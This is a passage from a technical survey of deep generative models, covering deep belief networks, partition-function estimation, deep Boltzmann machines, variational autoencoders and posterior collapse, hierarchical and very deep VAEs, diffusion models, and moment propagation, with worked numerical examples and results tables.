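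The result is a DBN. Its top two layers form an undirected RBM, and the layers below form a sigmoid belief network with connections directed down towards the data. Once the second RBM differs from the first, the prior is no longer complementary, so it no longer cancels explaining away. The upward pass with the frozen weights therefore gives only an approximate posterior $Q$.

The argument for adding a layer anyway uses the variational bound. The joint log-probability in the bound splits into $\log p(h) + \log p(v \mid h)$, and with the first layer frozen, training the second RBM changes only $\log p(h)$. Raising the bound therefore means fitting the second RBM to the inferred hidden states by maximum likelihood. If the second RBM starts as an upside-down copy of the first, the DBN starts as the same model as the first RBM, $Q$ is the DBN's exact posterior, and the bound equals the log-probability.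 Any increase in the bound then also raises the log-probability above its starting value.

The guarantee is weaker for the third and later layers. The bound no longer starts out equal to the log-probability, so it can rise by becoming tighter while the log-probability falls. According to *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann Machines* (Salakhutdinov and Hinton, 2012), even this weaker guarantee requires each new RBM to start from the weights of the previous one and follow the true gradient of the log-likelihood. The guarantee applies only to training data, and in practice people violate these conditions by using contrastive divergence, random starting weights and layers of different sizes.

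### Measuring the result: the partition function

To find out whether another layer helps on new data, one needs the probabilities the model gives to test images. The hidden units of an RBM are easy to sum out, because they are independent given $v$:

$$p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\sum_i a_i v_i} \prod_j \Big(1 + e^{\,b_j + \sum_i v_i w_{ij}}\Big).$$

With 500 hidden units the product has 500 factors, one for each unit. But computing $Z$ exactly still takes $2^{500}$ terms.

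One can instead estimate the ratio of $Z$ to the partition function $Z_0$ of a simpler model. In the RBM with two units and a weight of 1, setting the weight to zero makes all four joint states equally likely, with $Z_0 = 4$. Restoring the weight multiplies $e^{-E}$ by $e$ in the state where both units are on and by 1 in the other three. The average factor is $(3+e)/4 = 1.43$, so $Z = 4 \times 1.43 = 5.72$, which is correct. With hundreds of units, the average has to be estimated from samples of the simpler model, and the estimate fails because a few states contribute most of $Z$ and the samples almost never include them.

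Annealed importance sampling covers the distance in small steps. Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, applied it to RBMs:

1. Define a series of models between the simple one and the trained one, with the weights phased in gradually as a number $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1.
2. Draw a state from the simple model.
3. Compute the ratio of the state's unnormalised probabilities under the next model and the current one, and multiply the run's weight by it.
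4. Resample the state with one round of Gibbs sampling in the next model, and repeat from step 3 until $\beta$ reaches 1.
5. Average the weights of many runs and multiply by the known $Z_0$.

The estimate took about 10 minutes for an RBM with 500 hidden units, using 14,500 intermediate models and 100 runs. For three RBMs with 20 or 25 hidden units, small enough to compute $\ln Z$ exactly by enumeration, the estimates of $\ln Z$ were off by 0.02, 0.16 and 1.11. An error in $\ln Z$ shifts the log-probability of every image by the same amount. The method usually underestimates $Z$ slightly, which makes models look a little better than they are, but it occasionally overestimates $Z$ by a large amount.

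The table shows average log-probabilities of test images of handwritten digits, in nats. For the DBNs, the numbers are estimated lower bounds.

| Gibbs steps in contrastive divergence | RBM, 500 hidden units | DBN, 2,000 units added on top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −125.5 | −100.6 |
| 3 | −105.5 | −98.3 |
| up to 25 | −86.3 | −86.2 |

Training the single RBM more carefully gained 39 nats, far more than adding a second layer did in any row. The second layer improved a badly trained RBM by about 25 nats but gave no measurable gain with a well-trained one, so much of its benefit came from compensating for CD-1. Even when Salakhutdinov and Murray started the second RBM as an upside-down copy of the first, as the theory requires, the bound reached only $-86.0$.

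### One image, up and down the network

The network that made DBNs famous had 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 500 units each, and a top layer of 2,000 units. The top RBM took input from the second hidden layer and ten label units, and the whole network had about 1.7 million weights. Hinton and colleagues trained it on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.

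In the final stage of training, the algorithm uses an image's pixel intensities to compute 500 probabilities for the first hidden layer, then draws a binary state from each. It uses these states to compute the probabilities for the second hidden layer, draws again, and continues this way to the top. The top RBM then runs for a few rounds of Gibbs sampling. On the way back down, the algorithm draws states at each hidden layer but keeps the probabilities for the pixels. The network uses a different procedure to classify test images.

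| Layer | Training by up and down passes | Classifying a test image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, going up | intensities | intensities |
| First 500 hidden units | draws | probabilities |
| Second 500 hidden units | draws | probabilities |
| 2,000 top units | draws | summed out by formula |
| Labels | given, then probabilities | ten probabilities |
| Pixels, going down | probabilities | not used |

During training, repeated passes with the same image give different hidden states. Second-layer units are correlated across passes because they receive input from the same randomly sampled first-layer units. First-layer features that explain the same pen stroke don't compete during the upward pass, because no information returns from the layers above.

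In the classification pass, the 500 probabilities of the first layer completely describe the approximate posterior. The second layer treats these probabilities as if they were states, so the pass carries only means from there on. The label step is exact given the second layer's values, because the formula for $p(v)$ sums over all $2^{2000}$ states of the top layer for each of the ten labels, and $Z$ cancels when the results are compared. The only uncertainty left in the output is in the ten label probabilities.

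Hinton and colleagues also tried classifying with random samples of the units' states instead of their means. A single random upward pass raised the error by about half a percentage point, while averaging over 20 random passes gave nearly the same error as one deterministic pass. However, most test digits are unambiguous. Of the 9,875 images that the network classified correctly, only 49 had a second label whose probability was within 0.3 of the first. Error rates on such data therefore provide little evidence of how well means would work on ambiguous images.

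To generate a digit, one fixes a label, runs Gibbs sampling in the top RBM, and makes one downward pass. Successive samples for the same label have visibly different shapes. All the pixels depend on the same random sample from the top RBM, which keeps them consistent with each other. The final pixel probabilities leave out only the independent noise in each pixel.

Means also replaced samples when RBMs were stacked in the 2006 experiment. In theory, the next RBM should be trained on hidden states drawn from the posterior, but the experiment used the hidden probabilities themselves. This keeps the variation between images but drops the spread of hidden states compatible with a single image.

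### The 2006 result and what came after

Layer-by-layer training took a few hours per layer and gave a test error of 2.49%. Another 300 sweeps of up-and-down training reduced it to 1.39%, and continuing with the full training set reduced it to 1.25%. Training took about a week in all. Among methods given no information about which pixels are neighbours, the best networks trained by backpropagation had error rates of 1.51% and 1.53%, and a support vector machine, a leading classifier of the time, had 1.4%. Convolutional networks, which use that information, had already reached 0.4% with artificially distorted extra training images.

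The DBN's lead of 15 test images over the support vector machine was small, but the result mattered because it came from a generative model with several hidden layers, which few people had managed to train, and because it suggested a way to train deep classifiers. The method copies the DBN's upward weights into an ordinary sigmoid network, adds an output layer for the labels, and trains the whole network with backpropagation. Salakhutdinov and Hinton report an error of 1.2% for a DBN used this way and 1.6% for a network with random starting weights.

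This step turns the DBN back into a mean-only network, and backpropagation can change the weights so that they no longer describe a posterior. The random hidden units then affect the result only through the weights from which this training started. Hinton suggests in his guide that stopping the generative training early may save time when the goal is classification.

Researchers later dropped this pre-training too. With ReLU units, better-scaled random starting weights, dropout and much larger labelled datasets, backpropagation could train deep classifiers from scratch. Variational autoencoders, autoregressive networks and diffusion models replaced DBNs for generating data.

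*Cross-Block Conditioning in Deep Boltzmann Machines for Statistical Data Fusion* (Niimi, 2026) tests the effect of generative pre-training in a small model. It compares pre-trained networks with randomly initialised ones of the same size on two datasets, one of grocery purchases and one of census records. On the purchase data, pre-training raised accuracy by 0.19 percentage points with 500 training rows, but the gain was indistinguishable from zero with more than 1,000. On the census data, pre-training helped only with 500 rows.

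### Deep Boltzmann machines

In a DBN, inference for the lower layers ignores the layers above. The deep Boltzmann machine, which Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2009), in *Deep Boltzmann Machines*, introduced, makes all connections undirected, so that a middle layer receives input from both sides:

$$p(h^{(1)}_j = 1 \mid v, h^{(2)}) = S\Big(\sum_i w^{(1)}_{ij} v_i + \sum_m w^{(2)}_{jm} h^{(2)}_m\Big).$$

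(This formula omits the biases.) The posterior no longer factorises, so inference uses mean-field updates, which replace the states in the formula with their current means.

Suppose a "wheel" unit in the first hidden layer receives a total of $-2$ from its bias and a blurred patch of pixels, plus $+4$ if a "car" unit in the second layer is on. The car unit receives a total of $-1$ from its bias and a clearly visible roof, plus $+4$ if the wheel unit is on. Without input from the car unit, the wheel unit has a probability of 0.12 of being on. If the car unit starts at 0.5, the updates take the wheel unit to 0.50, then 0.72, then 0.81, and they settle at 0.84 for the wheel and 0.91 for the car. The roof raises the wheel's probability through the car unit, which can't happen in a single upward pass.

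The exact probabilities in this example are 0.68 and 0.73. Feedback improves the mean-field estimates, but they overshoot these values and become too confident. This happens because the two units reinforce each other and the factorised distribution can't represent their tendency to be on or off together.

Training needs both averages in the RBM's learning rule. Salakhutdinov and Hinton use mean-field inference for the average that depends on the data. They warn against using it for the other average, which has a minus sign in the rule, because learning would then push the model away from the approximation instead of towards it. They estimate that average with 100 Markov chains that run throughout training. Such chains mix very slowly, and Salakhutdinov (2010), in *Learning Deep Boltzmann Machines Using Adaptive MCMC*, warns that they often get trapped in one mode, which makes learning unstable.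 The method usually still works because learning raises the energy of the states the chains currently occupy, which drives the chains out of those states.

Using mean-field inference to estimate the data-dependent average affects what the model learns. If an image has two good explanations, mean-field inference settles on one, and learning makes that one more probable. Training therefore reduces the posterior spread that the approximation would discard. Salakhutdinov and Hinton think this may be useful, because it is hard to attach an action to an input that has several competing representations. On 100 test digits, the estimated gap between the log-probability and its bound was only 0.5 nats, which is less than the 0.69 nat gap that would result from missing one of two equally good explanations. This is good evidence that the factorised posterior suits these digits, but not that it would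 suit ambiguous images.

As a model of digits, the machine with two hidden layers of 500 and 1,000 units reached a bound of $-84.6$ nats per test image, against $-86.0$ for the best DBN. A Boltzmann machine with a single hidden layer of 500 interconnected units reached $-84.7$, so depth added almost nothing by this measure. Depth did improve classification, with MNIST error rates of 0.95% for the two-layer machine, 1.01% for the three-layer machine and 1.27% for the single-layer one.

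The 0.95% error came from a deterministic network, as with the DBN. Salakhutdinov and Hinton ran mean-field inference on each image, gave the resulting second-layer means to an ordinary network as extra inputs alongside the pixels, and trained that network with backpropagation. Learning from unlabelled images helped most when labels were scarce. With labels for only 600 of the 60,000 training images, the error was 4.8%, compared with 8.1% for a stack of pre-trained autoencoders.

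Slow inference is the main practical drawback of deep Boltzmann machines. In *Efficient Learning of Deep Boltzmann Machines*, Salakhutdinov and Larochelle (2010) report that mean-field inference takes 25 to 50 times as long as a single bottom-up pass, and training has to repeat it for every example. To speed it up, they use a separate recognition network to estimate the means of all hidden layers in one upward pass, followed by one combined top-down and bottom-up pass. This takes at most three times as long as inference in a DBN. They found that the top-down part was critical to performance.

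### Uses in 2026

Boltzmann machines are still in use, mostly at a scale that would have been ordinary in 2006. Physics is the most active area, because the models describe interacting binary variables directly. *Probabilistic Computers for Neural Quantum States* (2025) trains deep Boltzmann machines to represent the quantum state of a 30 by 30 lattice of spins, using special hardware for sampling. *Solving Classical and Quantum Spin Glasses with Deep Boltzmann Quantum States* (2026) applies them to disordered magnets, and *Distributed Quantum-Centric Supercomputing with Multi-Layered Generative Learning for Intermolecular Interactions* (2026) uses RBMs in a quantum-chemistry calculation. Theoretical work can use even smaller models. *Going deep, reaching further* (2026), on what Boltzmann machines can represent efficiently, includes a test with only 4,096 visible patterns, so a laptop can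 compute exact gradients without contrastive divergence.

Several projects use a trained machine as a fixed encoder. *Classifying Directional Trajectories Near Criticality in the Three-State Majority-Vote Model* (Valle and Ruz, 2026) simulates 784 agents who tend to adopt the majority opinion of their neighbours. A DBN with layers of 4,096, 225 and 81 units (about 4.2 million weights) compresses each of some 60,000 snapshots into 81 numbers. These numbers only partly separate the four kinds of trajectory studied, and a recurrent network then classifies the trajectories by reading 50 snapshots in sequence. *Exploration of the generative capabilities of Boltzmann machines applied to social systems* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that DBNs can reconstruct such systems from noisy inputs, with quality falling gradually as the noise grows. *Three-in-One World Model* (2026), a marketing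 model, passes the mean-field activations of a frozen machine with 64, 32 and 16 hidden units to small predictors, so the predictors receive means without any spread.

Niimi's study makes more use of the joint distribution. It combines two surveys that share background questions but cover different topics, such as work and housing, and no one answers questions on both. The model has 64 and 32 hidden units, trains on 500 to 10,000 rows, and runs 10 mean-field passes per example. At test time, one can fix the answers about work, and the updates then change the predictions about housing through the hidden layers.

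Doing so raised accuracy in all 40 combinations of sample size and number of shared questions, by an average of 0.19 percentage points on the purchase data and 0.36 on the census data. Unlike the gains from pre-training, these did not shrink with more data. They are small, and someone with real data of this kind couldn't check them, because no row contains both sets of answers. The machine trained only as a generative model, without Niimi's additional training for prediction, was the least accurate of the five main variants on both datasets.

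## Variational autoencoders and models with several latent layers

Training a deep Boltzmann machine requires long-running Markov chains, and the score-function gradients that work for binary units are noisy. A variational autoencoder (VAE) avoids both problems by using continuous latent variables, so ordinary backpropagation can train its inference and generative networks together. Two papers introduced the method independently: *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) and *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014).

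### From an image to a distribution and back

One training step for an image $x$ goes as follows:

1. The encoder, an ordinary network, reads the image and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent variable.
2. For each latent variable, the algorithm draws a random number $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) and computes $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$.
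3. The decoder, a second ordinary network, turns the sampled values into a distribution over images, for example a probability for each binary pixel.
4. Backpropagation adjusts both networks to raise the variational bound.

The bound is the one used for belief networks, rearranged into two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

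The first term is large when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution $q$ moves away from the prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian. Kingma and Welling found that one sample of $z$ per image was enough for training with batches of about 100 images. To generate a new image, one draws $z$ from the prior and runs only the decoder.

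In the experiments on handwritten digits, the encoder and decoder each had a layer of 500 deterministic hidden units. The VAE learned faster than wake-sleep with the same encoder and reached a higher bound in every comparison.

A VAE therefore keeps a distribution at only one or a few layers. The encoder's hidden units pass on single numbers, and so do the decoder's once the algorithm has drawn $z$. The decoder's activations vary between draws, but a single pass does not represent this variation.

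### Why gradients pass through the sample

If a program draws $z$ directly from a Gaussian, backpropagation stops there because no formula connects the sampled number to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The reparameterisation trick is to write $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, which moves the randomness into $\epsilon$, a variable that doesn't depend on the network. For a given $\epsilon$, the derivative of $z$ is 1 with respect to $\mu$ and $\epsilon$ with respect to $\sigma$.

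If the loss is $z^2$, its expected value is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, so at $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ the true gradients are 2 for $\mu$ and 1 for $\sigma$. With the reparameterised estimator, a draw of $\epsilon = 0.6$ gives $z = 1.3$ and gradient estimates of $2z = 2.6$ and $2z\epsilon = 1.56$. Both estimates are correct on average, and the one for $\mu$ has a standard deviation of 1. The score-function estimate for $\mu$, without a baseline, has a standard deviation of about 4.7, so it needs about 22 times as many samples for the same accuracy. It uses only the value of the loss at each sample, whereas the reparameterised estimate uses the slope.

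According to Rezende and colleagues, the variance of the score-function estimate grows in proportion to the number of latent variables, while that of their Gaussian estimator stays below a constant, so the Gaussian estimator's advantage grows with the size of the model.

The trick doesn't extend to binary units, because a tiny change in the probability of being on almost never changes the draw.

### What a precise latent value costs

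For one latent variable, the KL penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big).$$

The penalty is zero only when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, as in the prior. The table shows its value for a mean of 1.

| Standard deviation $\sigma$ | KL penalty in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 2.31 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 |

Every further tenfold reduction in $\sigma$ adds about 2.3 nats, so the penalty grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. A plain autoencoder encodes each image as a single point, which corresponds to $\sigma = 0$ and would make the penalty infinite. Because it trains on reconstruction error alone, it can put its codes anywhere and leave gaps between them, where the decoder has not been trained to produce sensible images. A VAE's decoder has to reconstruct each image from points throughout a region around the encoded mean,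 and the penalty keeps these regions close to the prior.

A small linear example shows how wide the regions should be. Suppose the data are single numbers with variance 4 and the decoder's output has Gaussian noise with variance 1. The best linear decoder multiplies $z$ by $\sqrt{3}$, because the total variance is then $3 + 1 = 4$, which matches the data. The exact posterior then has $\sigma = 0.5$ for every data point, and the average penalty is 0.69 nats. A more precise code would raise the penalty by more than it improved the reconstruction.

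### What a diagonal Gaussian leaves out

The usual encoder outputs a diagonal Gaussian, which is factorised, so explaining away causes the same trouble here as it does with binary causes. Suppose $x = z_1 + z_2$ plus noise with variance 0.1. Once $x$ is known, a larger $z_1$ makes a smaller $z_2$ more likely. In the exact posterior, each variable has a standard deviation of 0.72, and their correlation is $-0.91$. The best diagonal Gaussian has no correlation and standard deviations of 0.30, less than half the exact values. Its bound is 0.88 nats below the log-probability of the data. No single Gaussian, diagonal or not, can represent two separate explanations of an image.

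Kingma and Welling call the diagonal form a simplifying choice rather than a limitation of the method. A full covariance matrix for $K$ latent variables takes on the order of $K^3$ operations per layer. Rezende and colleagues propose a cheaper form for the inverse covariance,

$$C^{-1} = D + uu^{\top},$$

where $D$ is diagonal and $u$ is a single vector. Its cost grows only in proportion to $K$, and it fits the example above exactly. On binary images of digits, it improved the negative log-likelihood from 87.30 to 86.60 nats, compared with 91.3 for wake-sleep. The gain of 0.7 nats is small, perhaps because joint training steers the decoder towards models whose posteriors suit the encoder.

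The encoder can also be wrong about individual images, since one network has to produce the posterior for all of them. Rezende and colleagues had to add noise to its inputs and samples during training because the encoder otherwise gave poor inferences on new data.

### Posterior collapse

A latent variable is useful only if the gain in reconstruction exceeds its KL penalty. Otherwise the encoder can output $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image, which makes the penalty zero. The decoder then receives pure noise from that variable and learns to ignore it. This is called posterior collapse, and it may affect a few latent variables or all of them.

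Some collapse is harmless, because a model with more latent variables than are needed to model the data should leave some unused. Collapse is a failure when a useful variable goes unused. This is likely with a powerful decoder, such as an autoregressive one, which can model images well without any latent variable.

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) show in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that the KL term, often blamed for posterior collapse, is not always the cause. A linear VAE corresponds to probabilistic PCA, whose exact log-likelihood can already have local maxima with collapsed variables. They prove that the variational bound adds no spurious maxima in the linear case.

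The decoder's noise level also affects how much the decoder uses $z$. In the linear example, raising the noise variance from 1 to 3 lowers the average penalty from 0.69 to 0.14 nats. At a variance of 4, noise accounts for all the variation in the data, and the best decoder ignores $z$. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that nonlinear VAEs also collapse when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most. In a test with eight-dimensional Gaussian data and a largest eigenvalue of 1, the KL term of a nonlinear VAE fell to zero at a decoder variance of 1, as predicted.

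The criterion is based on whether the collapsed solution is stable, but a stable solution need not be the best one. Suppose the data are 0 in 98% of cases and $+10$ or $-10$ in 1% each, giving a variance of 2. With a decoder variance of 3, the criterion predicts collapse. But a nonlinear decoder can output $\pm 10$ for latent values beyond about $\pm 2.3$ and 0 elsewhere. With suitable encoder outputs, this model's bound is about 0.12 nats per example higher than the collapsed model's. For data with rare, extreme values, the threshold is therefore more useful as a warning of where training may get stuck than as a limit on what a VAE can encode.

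### Keeping latent variables in use

Collapse can also happen early in training, before the decoder has learned to use a variable. In *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (2016), Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues observed that variables that collapsed early stayed inactive. Their remedy, warm-up, multiplies the KL term by a factor that rises from 0 to 1. In their digit experiments, it rose over the first 200 passes through the data. Training starts with a deterministic autoencoder and gradually turns it into a VAE. Other methods give the KL term a permanently lower weight, or penalize it only above a set threshold.

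Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, traces collapse to two causes that reinforce each other. First, the KL term pushes $\sigma$ towards 1 with a force of $1/\sigma - \sigma$, and the reconstruction term pushes back. If the reconstruction force fades faster than the KL force as $\sigma$ approaches 1, the latent variable collapses. Second, as $\sigma$ grows, the noise hides more of the encoder's output from the decoder, so losing the rest harms reconstruction less.

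Demisse's method draws $z = \mu + \sigma^{\lambda}\epsilon$ with $\lambda$ above 1, but still computes the penalty from $\sigma$. This reduced the number of collapsed variables from 16 to 1 on binary digit images and from 13 to 0 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. However, the penalty no longer matches the noise. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$, the actual noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the penalty should be 1.42 nats, but the method uses 0.82. The objective is therefore no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. The reported improvement of up to 0.33 bits per dimension is in reconstruction, which doesn't by itself show that the generative model is better.

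Likelihood alone can't reveal collapse either. Demisse compared two models with autoregressive decoders that scored almost the same, 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, although their use of the latent code differed by a factor of 6.2.

Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, define posterior collapse locally, around individual data points. To prevent different latent values from having the same effect, they add a loss for reconstructing the latent values. This loss works with any architecture, whereas earlier methods restricted the network's architecture.

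### Several latent layers

Stacking latent layers is one way to avoid the limits of a diagonal Gaussian. In the example where $x = z_1 + z_2$ plus noise, the encoder can first draw $z_1$ with variance 0.52, then $z_2$ with variance 0.09 around a mean that depends on the sampled $z_1$. Each step uses a one-dimensional Gaussian, but together they reproduce the exact posterior, including the correlation between $z_1$ and $z_2$.

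The first hierarchical VAEs inferred their layers from the bottom up, drawing each layer from the one below, while the generative network ran from the top down. In practice the upper layers tended to collapse onto the prior. Sønderby and colleagues found that this happened to every layer above the second in a plain five-layer VAE.

Their ladder VAE infers the layers in the same order in which the model generates them. A deterministic upward pass computes a suggested mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ for each layer. A downward pass then combines these with the mean $\mu_p$ and variance $\sigma_p^2$ that the generative network predicts from the layer above:

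$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma^{-2} + \sigma_p^{-2}}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2\big(\hat\mu\,\hat\sigma^{-2} + \mu_p\,\sigma_p^{-2}\big).$$

If the estimate from the image has mean 2 and variance 0.25, and the prediction from the layer above has mean 0 and variance 1, combining them gives a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.2. The variances determine the weights, so the less certain source gets less weight. A network that passed on only means would have no basis for choosing the weights.

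The table gives the bound on the test log-likelihood for Omniglot, in nats, so higher is better.

| Latent layers | Plain VAE | With batch normalisation | With normalisation and warm-up | Ladder VAE, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −111.2 | −105.6 | −104.5 | – |
| 2 | −110.6 | −105.5 | −102.6 | −102.6 |
| 5 | −110.5 | −105.5 | −102.5 | −102.1 |

Most of the improvement came from batch normalisation and warm-up, which together added 8 nats with five layers, while the ladder structure added 0.4. On MNIST digits, the five-layer ladder VAE reached a bound of $-85.23$, against $-87.49$ for the best ordinary VAE. More accurate estimates of the log-likelihood were $-82.12$ and $-82.74$ respectively, so nearly three quarters of the ladder VAE's lead in the bound came from a tighter bound rather than a better model. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, no model improved with more than three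 layers.

The ladder structure still influenced later models. *Learning deep autoregressive models for hierarchical data* (2021) describes the link between inference and generation as essential for training models with several latent layers efficiently, and traces it through a series of later architectures. These had up to 30 latent layers by 2020.

### Very deep VAEs

*Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* (Child, 2020) gives a theoretical reason for using many layers. If a VAE has one latent layer for each number in an image, the encoder can copy one number into each layer and the prior can predict each layer from those before it. The VAE is then exactly an autoregressive model. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels would need 3,072 layers, but fewer are enough if many details are independent of each other once the overall scene is known, because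 one layer can sample them all at once.

To separate depth from model size, Child trained networks with the same 41 million parameters and varied the number of dependent layers by making neighbouring layers within a group independent of each other. The loss on small ImageNet photographs fell from 4.30 bits per dimension with 3 dependent layers to 3.95 with 48. Going from 24 layers to 48 accounted for only 0.03 of that drop.

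Larger versions set records for VAEs at the time. The table shows bits per dimension, where lower is better. The VAE figures are upper bounds.

| Images | Very deep VAE | Latent layers | PixelCNN-type model | Best autoregressive model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.87 | 45 | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 | 3.80 | 78 | 3.83 | 3.77 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 3.52 | 75 | 3.57 | 3.44 |

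Child's title says that very deep VAEs can outperform autoregressive models on images. This was true for PixelCNN, a convolutional autoregressive model, but autoregressive transformers still had better likelihoods on all three datasets. The VAE's clearer advantage was generating an image in one network pass instead of one pass per dimension.

Every layer in this model is a diagonal Gaussian, so the model gets its flexibility from conditioning each layer on earlier draws. In a model of face photographs, the low-resolution layers held less than 1% of the latent variables but almost entirely determined the global features of the face. Whether layers collapsed depended on apparently minor design choices. When Child used a learned method to enlarge the low-resolution layers, the first 13 of 73 layers encoded nothing. Without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the first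 45 encoded nothing. Copying each value to the neighbouring positions kept all the layers in use, without warm-up.

### Diffusion models as VAEs with a fixed encoder

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Chen classes it as a sequential latent-variable model, and Child describes it as a deep VAE with a posterior given by a formula. The encoder is a noising process with nothing to learn. It turns an image $x_0$ into a series of noisier versions,

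$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. This has the same form as a VAE's sample, a mean plus scaled noise. For a pixel with value 1 and $a_t = 0.64$, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.6. At $a_t = 0.0001$, the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian is only 0.00005 nats.

The last latent layer has thus collapsed onto the prior by design, and the intermediate versions contain the information about the image. At each step, the posterior of the slightly cleaner version, given the noisier one and the original image, is a Gaussian with a known formula. The decoder has to match this posterior without access to the original, and the variational bound adds up the KL divergences over all steps. Because the encoder is fixed, training can't make the intermediate layers uninformative, as it can in a VAE. However, the latent variables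 are as large as the image, and generation takes many network passes.

The network inside each step is usually deterministic. It computes a mean, the sampler adds noise to it, and the next step receives the result, so the random draws happen between passes through the network.

### A distribution inside every unit

*Variational Distributional Neuron* (Ruffenach, 2026) goes further than a stochastic layer by making each hidden unit a small VAE. Each unit computes a mean and a standard deviation from its input and draws one value. The training loss is the prediction error plus a multiple of the average KL penalty over the units. To prevent collapse, a controller keeps each unit's average squared mean within a set range. Another term ties the means to their earlier values in a time series.

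The tests use 336 past time steps to forecast the next 96. Ruffenach compared the network with a deterministic one of the same architecture. A follow-up, *Exploring the Dimensions of a Variational Neuron* (2026), adds the result for exchange rates. The table shows mean squared errors on the test data.

| Dataset | Deterministic units | Variational units |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.139 | 0.466 |
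| Road traffic | 0.371 | 1.116 |
| Weather | 0.177 | 0.189 |
| Exchange rates | 0.099 | 0.180 |

The deterministic network had the lower average error on all four forecasting tests, though on weather the difference was about the size of the variation between runs. Removing the time-series term reduced the variational network's error on electricity use to 0.217, still worse than the deterministic network's 0.139. Ruffenach says the aim is to make the units' internal uncertainty measurable and controllable, not to reduce error. But the forecast often uses only the units' means, so the spread inside them doesn't reach the output directly. The tests also measure only error, so they can't show whether the spread is a good guide to how wrong a forecast may be.

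In the follow-up, giving each unit more latent dimensions mostly made the results worse. On electricity use, the validation error rose from 0.21 with one dimension to 0.87 with sixteen. Results on tabular data were mixed. Variational units had a lower error in predicting the strength of concrete (0.198 against 0.305) but a higher one on Boston house prices (0.381 against 0.305). Ruffenach also acknowledges that the units don't optimise separate variational bounds, because no unit has its own target.

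The best result so far is in language modelling. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) replaced the feed-forward part of small transformers with variational units and trained them on about 20,000 examples of writing prompts and stories. This lowered perplexity from 119.0 to 105.3. The deterministic version began to overfit after its third pass through the data, while the variational one kept improving through all five, so some of the gain may come from noise acting as regularisation. A comparison with dropout would help to settle this.

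The variational model's probabilities were less well calibrated than the deterministic model's, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.051 compared with 0.035. In a smaller test with 2,000 examples, the variational model was better calibrated. Its predictions varied between passes, which a deterministic model's cannot do. However, the KL terms of the second and third layers were close to zero, so the first layer held nearly all the latent information.

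## Passing variance through the layers along with the mean

A variational autoencoder draws samples at its latent layers and passes single numbers through the layers between them. Moment propagation needs no samples, because every unit passes on a mean and a variance, and the next layer uses formulas to compute its own from them. One pass therefore gives both a prediction and its variance. The formulas also use the variances to correct the means, which a mean-only pass can't do. The same formulas apply whether the uncertainty comes from the input, from random units or from the weights.

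### Rules for a single layer

The rule for a weighted sum $y = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ with fixed weights is exact:

$$\mu_y = \sum_i w_i\mu_i + b, \qquad \sigma_y^2 = \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j) \approx \sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2.$$

The last step, the diagonal approximation, ignores all covariances between different inputs. A layer of $n$ units then passes on $2n$ numbers instead of about $n^2/2$, and computing the variances takes only one more matrix multiplication.

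If the weights are uncertain too, and independent of the inputs, each input contributes

$$(\mu_w^2 + \sigma_w^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\mu_x^2$$

to the variance. For a weight with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the variance is 2.25 if the input is exactly 3 and 6.5 if the input has mean 3 and standard deviation 1.

Nonlinear functions need an assumption about the shape of the input distribution, and the usual one is that the weighted sum is Gaussian. For a ReLU unit whose weighted sum has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the output moments are then

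$$\mu' = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma'^2 = \sigma^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu'(\mu - \mu'),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, credit these formulas to Frey and Hinton, who published them in 1999 in a paper on belief networks with Gaussian noise.

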